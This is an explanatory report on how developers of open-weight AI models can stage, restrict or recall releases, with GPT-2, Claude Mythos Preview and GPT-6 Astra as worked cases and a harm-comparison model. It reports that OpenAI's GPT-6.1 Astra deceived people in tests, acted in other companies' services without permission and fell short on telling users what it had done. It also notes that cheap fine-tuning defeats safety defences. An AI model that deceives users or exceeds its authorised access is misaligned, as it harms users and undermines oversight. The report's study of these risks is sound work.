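According to *Open Technical Problems*, inventors often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The stronger defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge. Even a defence that resisted thousands of steps might not be much of an obstacle, because an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

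Removing dangerous material from the training data looks more durable, since it is harder to bring out knowledge that a model never had. In some experiments it has considerably reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. But a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject can still answer questions about it when the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper. Filtering is also harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

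None of these methods gives the developer an off switch. Weights are only numbers, and they cannot check whether a licence has expired. The program that runs them could check, but a user can replace the program. A real off switch has to keep some necessary part out of the user's hands, and researchers have proposed three ways of doing so:

- Hardware locking ties a model to secure processors that refuse to run it without authorisation. Few users have suitable hardware, and it is unclear whether the approach would be practical.
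- Split deployment gives users most of the model but keeps some of its layers on the developer's server. The developer can disable every copy by closing the server. Users have to wait for data to travel back and forth, and attackers can reconstruct the missing part if it is small.
- Encrypted models run only on inputs that the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, about a hundredth as many as Mage-Flow has.

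A model released in any of these ways would not be open-weight in the usual sense, because nobody could run all of it independently. *Open Technical Problems* treats these methods as possible steps toward a full release, which would remove the off switch.

Developers report little use of these methods. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of ten leading open-weight language models released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. The documentation for six mentioned selecting or filtering data for safety, and only gpt-oss came with published tests of deliberate fine-tuning for harm. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training or any method of tracing copies. Some developers may have used such methods without saying so, but platforms could not use a tracing method they did not know about to carry out a recall.

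## Staged release compared with recall

In a staged release, a developer first offers a model to a few users or in a weaker version, and uses the time between steps to test it and let others prepare. After each step, the developer can widen access, wait or stop. A developer who recalls a model has already given it to everyone and is trying to get it back.

A company that holds back a harmless model can release it the next day and has lost only time, but if it publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it cannot collect the copies. Staged release gives the developer time to find out whether a model is dangerous before publishing its weights. The delay helps only if people use it to test the model or fix the systems it could attack.

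While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can undo a release step, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Publishing the weights removes that option, so all the testing has to come first. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its open-weight model gpt-oss indefinitely to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). OpenAI published the weights less than a month later.

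### GPT-2

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of believable text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It released the larger versions one at a time over the next nine months.

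| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between steps, OpenAI shared larger versions with researchers at several universities and watched for signs of misuse. In August the company said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who attempted a replication, had announced plans to publish a full-sized copy but decided against it after discussions with OpenAI and others.

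On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, published the weights of their own model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own model of that size. They had trained theirs with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such a model to learn to detect machine-written text.

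When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the largest version's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the version already available. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the largest version's text, but the company did not consider the detector reliable enough to use alone.

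The absence of misuse does not show that staging prevented any. GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous, in which case publishing everything in February would have done equally little harm. But OpenAI did learn from the earlier releases before making the later ones. By November, it had evidence that the full model's text would be only slightly more convincing than the previous version's, and it could not have got evidence about real-world use of the smaller versions without releasing them.

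### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much clearer potential for harm. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

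Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. It did not plan to make this version generally available, because it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model before relying on them for one like Mythos. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

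The defenders found flaws quickly. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

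Fixing the flaws took longer, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and gave these figures for the most serious flaws.

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Examined by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical after examination | 1,094 |
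| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports without a full check because maintainers had asked for them directly. Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had a known patch after six weeks. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so some patches were probably still to come. Others may have gone uncounted because the maintainers did not announce them. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

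A patch also has to reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who publish a fix but are slow to deliver it may therefore help attackers find the flaw.

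On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it still had to develop the safeguards for a general release. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone.

Fable 5 and Mythos have the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Fable 5 differs in that certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately made this filter cautious at first, so it also diverts some legitimate work. The company also launched Claude Mythos 5, a version with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted defenders.

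The restricted period lasted nine weeks, which gave large companies time to fix many flaws in their own products but was shorter than the 90 days maintainers normally get. Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5 internally and with outside attackers before the launch. But it released its safeguards publicly only a week after saying that adequate ones did not yet exist, so other people had little chance to judge whether they were ready.

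The restriction also failed to keep everyone out. A small group in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group was still using the model about two weeks later. The group reportedly did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating access through an outside supplier and had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

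Because Mythos Preview was a hosted model, Anthropic could still cut the group off once it identified their access. Later, the US government used its export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a statement linked from Anthropic's page. The company apologised to customers and said it was working to restore access.

Nobody appears to have estimated how many attacks the nine weeks prevented. The number of flaws found measures defenders' work, not harm avoided, and attackers might never have discovered some of those flaws.

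### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got access first, on 3 September 2026, so that they could deal with their vulnerabilities. Ordinary paying customers had to wait a matter of days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), while only a small group of trusted testers had the strongest hacking abilities. Most software can't be patched in a few days, so everyone else's protection depended mainly on the limits OpenAI had placed on the general version.

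On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had abandoned the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). In tests, the model had also deceived people more often than its predecessor did. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that it had acted in other companies' tools and services without asking permission.

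Because OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before launch, it had no customers to warn or copies to find. It released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. A rollback after launch would also have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would not have restored any files the model had deleted or taken back any messages it had sent.

An experimental model can cause harm before any customer has access to it, so cancelling its launch does not make it safe inside the company. For example, Geo News reported that one OpenAI model got into the database of Australia's health system. Staging deals with what happens after release, so developers need other precautions beforehand.

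### Publishing part of a paper

Researchers can also stage the publication of a paper by leaving out hazardous details or giving them only to vetted readers. The most famous attempt involved papers on how H5N1 bird flu viruses could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted the papers in 2011. That December an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

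Public-health officials and other scientists with a good reason to see the details were to get them separately, but there was no system for sharing them. Someone would have had to decide who qualified and make sure they kept the details secret. Leaving the details out also raised a legal problem, because export rules often exempt research that is fully public but not research shared privately.

Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The delay gave governments time to discuss the risks and review their rules, but partial publication had failed because there was no one to manage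 access.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested the software that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They used AI tools to design altered versions of harmful proteins and found that the software missed many of them. They worked privately with the software's developers on a fix before publishing. The improved software detected about 97 percent of the versions most likely to remain harmful.

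The paper is public, but readers have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva, for the sensitive data and code. The organisation checks who applicants are and why they want the material, and sets stricter conditions for the most hazardous parts. It can relax the conditions if the material becomes less dangerous. The arrangement also has long-term funding, so that access does not depend on a researcher continuing to respond to requests.

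This solves the main practical problem of 2012, but the organisation still cannot retrieve files that an approved reader passes on. As AI assistants get better at writing programs from a description, withholding a detail may give a few months' protection instead of the years it once gave.

### How long others take to catch up

A developer can delay its own release, but it usually cannot stop competitors from building an equivalent model. The delay is most useful before a competitor publishes its weights, because after that nobody can withdraw the capability from the public.

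Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in score was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of about three months.

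Hacking ability takes longer to match. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early October and early November 2026. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

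These figures are only a rough guide to how long staging can last. They are averages over past models, and a model that is unusually far ahead should be harder to match. Developers may train their models on problems like those in public tests, so an equal score does not guarantee equal performance in a real attack. People who rely on a home computer may also have to wait longer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards take up to a year to match the best closed ones.

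GPT-2 fits the pattern reasonably well, since Gokaslan and Cohen published their replica six months after OpenAI's announcement. The original paper described the method, which helped them. A developer that reveals less about how it built a model might gain some time, but its claims would be harder to check.

### A comparison over twelve months

Illustrative numbers make the difference between staging and recall easier to see. Suppose people cause 10 units of harm a month whenever they can use either a particular open-weight model or an equally capable open one, and a competitor publishes an equally capable open model after month 6. From then on, the harm is 10 units a month whatever the original developer does.

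If the developer publishes the weights at the start and leaves them up, the total over a year is 120. Suppose instead that it recalls them after month 1 and the recall cuts harm by 20 percent, the cut among new users in the earlier example of casual and determined users. There are then 10 units in the first month, 8 in each of the next five and 10 in each of the last six:

10 + (5 × 8) + (6 × 10) = 110

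A perfect recall would eliminate the harm in months 2 to 6 and leave 70. Withholding the model until the end of month 6 leaves only the 60 units that follow the competitor's release. In general,

total harm = 10 × [12 − e × (L − r)]

where e is the fraction by which the recall cuts harm, r is the number of months before the recall, and L is the number of months before an equivalent appears. Withholding has the same effect as a perfect recall at month 0. The table also gives the totals if the competitor takes four months, and if no equivalent appears during the year and the developer withholds its model throughout.

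| Developer's choice | Equivalent after month 4 | Equivalent after month 6 | No equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Recall after month 1, 20% effect | 114 | 110 | 98 |
| Perfect recall after month 1 | 90 | 70 | 10 |
| Withholding | 80 | 60 | 0 |

If an equivalent appears after month 6, withholding prevents 60 units of harm and the imperfect recall prevents 10. Most of that difference comes from the weakness of the recall rather than the one-month delay before it. Recall prevents even less harm if developers take longer to notice the problem. A perfect recall after month 3 would leave 90 units of harm, and one with a 20 percent effect would leave 114.

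If no equivalent appears, the harm depends on what the developer does after month 6. Publishing the weights then would cause 60 units of harm by the end of the year, and no competitor would be responsible for any of it. A fixed release date makes sense only if the developer expects the danger to have fallen by then, because defenders will have prepared or others will have published something similar.

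Defenders can reduce the harm further by repairing software during the first six months. If the repairs cut the harm from the competitor's model from 10 units a month to 6, withholding leaves a total of 36 units. An open release would also bring some of this benefit, because defenders could download the model too. If they finished the same repairs in six months, the total would be 60 + 36 = 96. Giving the model to more defenders might even speed up the repairs. If they finished in three months, the total would be 30 + (9 × 6) = 84, which is still more than twice the harm with withholding, because attackers would have the model during the repairs.

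How much a leak weakens staging depends on what leaks. If a few people get into a hosted model and cause 1 unit of harm a month until month 6, the total rises from 60 to 66. If someone steals the weights and they spread freely after month 2, the total rises to 100, and the developer has as little chance of recalling them as if it had published them. A developer who stages a release therefore has to protect the weights much more strictly than individual accounts.

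### The case against staging

The comparison counts only harm, but a capable model also has benefits. Suppose openly released weights would provide 15 units of benefit a month, measured on the same scale. Withholding them completely for six months would then lose 90 units of benefit to prevent 60 of harm. If vetted users could get 60 percent of the benefit during the delay without adding any harm, the loss would fall to 36 units and staging would be worthwhile. Critics and supporters of staging may therefore agree about the danger but disagree about how much good a small group of users can do.

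The staged release of Mythos left out most of the world's defenders. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Two months after the launch, about 200 organisations had been admitted or were due to be. One reply is that defenders can find and fix many flaws with less capable public models. Anthropic reported that companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. The best model may find flaws that those companies missed, but many defenders would struggle to repair even known flaws.

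Restricted access also makes it harder to check whether the developer is right about a model's danger. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, other researchers could not test its claims, and some accused the company of seeking publicity. A developer may exaggerate a model's danger to attract attention, or miss dangers that outsiders would have found. With open weights, any researcher can look for problems without the developer's permission.

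Developers can answer part of this criticism by admitting independent testers early. Anthropic reported that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a text, of the details of unpatched flaws. Once it releases those details, anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that the company had written down the same details in April. This lets outsiders check some of its claims later without helping attackers in the meantime, but it does not let them look for things the company never thought to test.

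The objection about power is harder to answer, because whoever chooses the first users also chooses which companies can protect themselves first, and may favour customers or allies. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly large American technology companies, and participants were to pay for the model once their free credits ran out. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the unauthorised forum group got Mythos before CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. It is therefore hard to argue that the selection process simply put the most important defenders first.

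Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that restrictions on open models could concentrate power in the largest laboratories and make other organisations depend on systems they cannot inspect. He accepts that releasing weights is effectively irreversible. Even so, he would let a government block a release only if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger, not just shift access to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, though he expected that one eventually would be.

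Buytaert's test resembles the comparison over twelve months. If an equivalent model is already available, L is zero and withholding prevents nothing. But Buytaert proposed the test for government bans, which could last indefinitely and apply to developers who object. A company that delays its own release for a few months needs much less evidence, because it can reverse the decision. Someone also has to gather the evidence before the weights are public, and temporary restricted access is one of the few ways to do that with real users.

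Developers can limit their own discretion by publishing the criteria for access and letting anyone apply. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. The company still decides who gets access. When it launched the project in April, it suggested that an independent body including companies and public institutions might eventually be better placed to run such work. Such a body could hear appeals from applicants a developer had rejected, including the developer's competitors.
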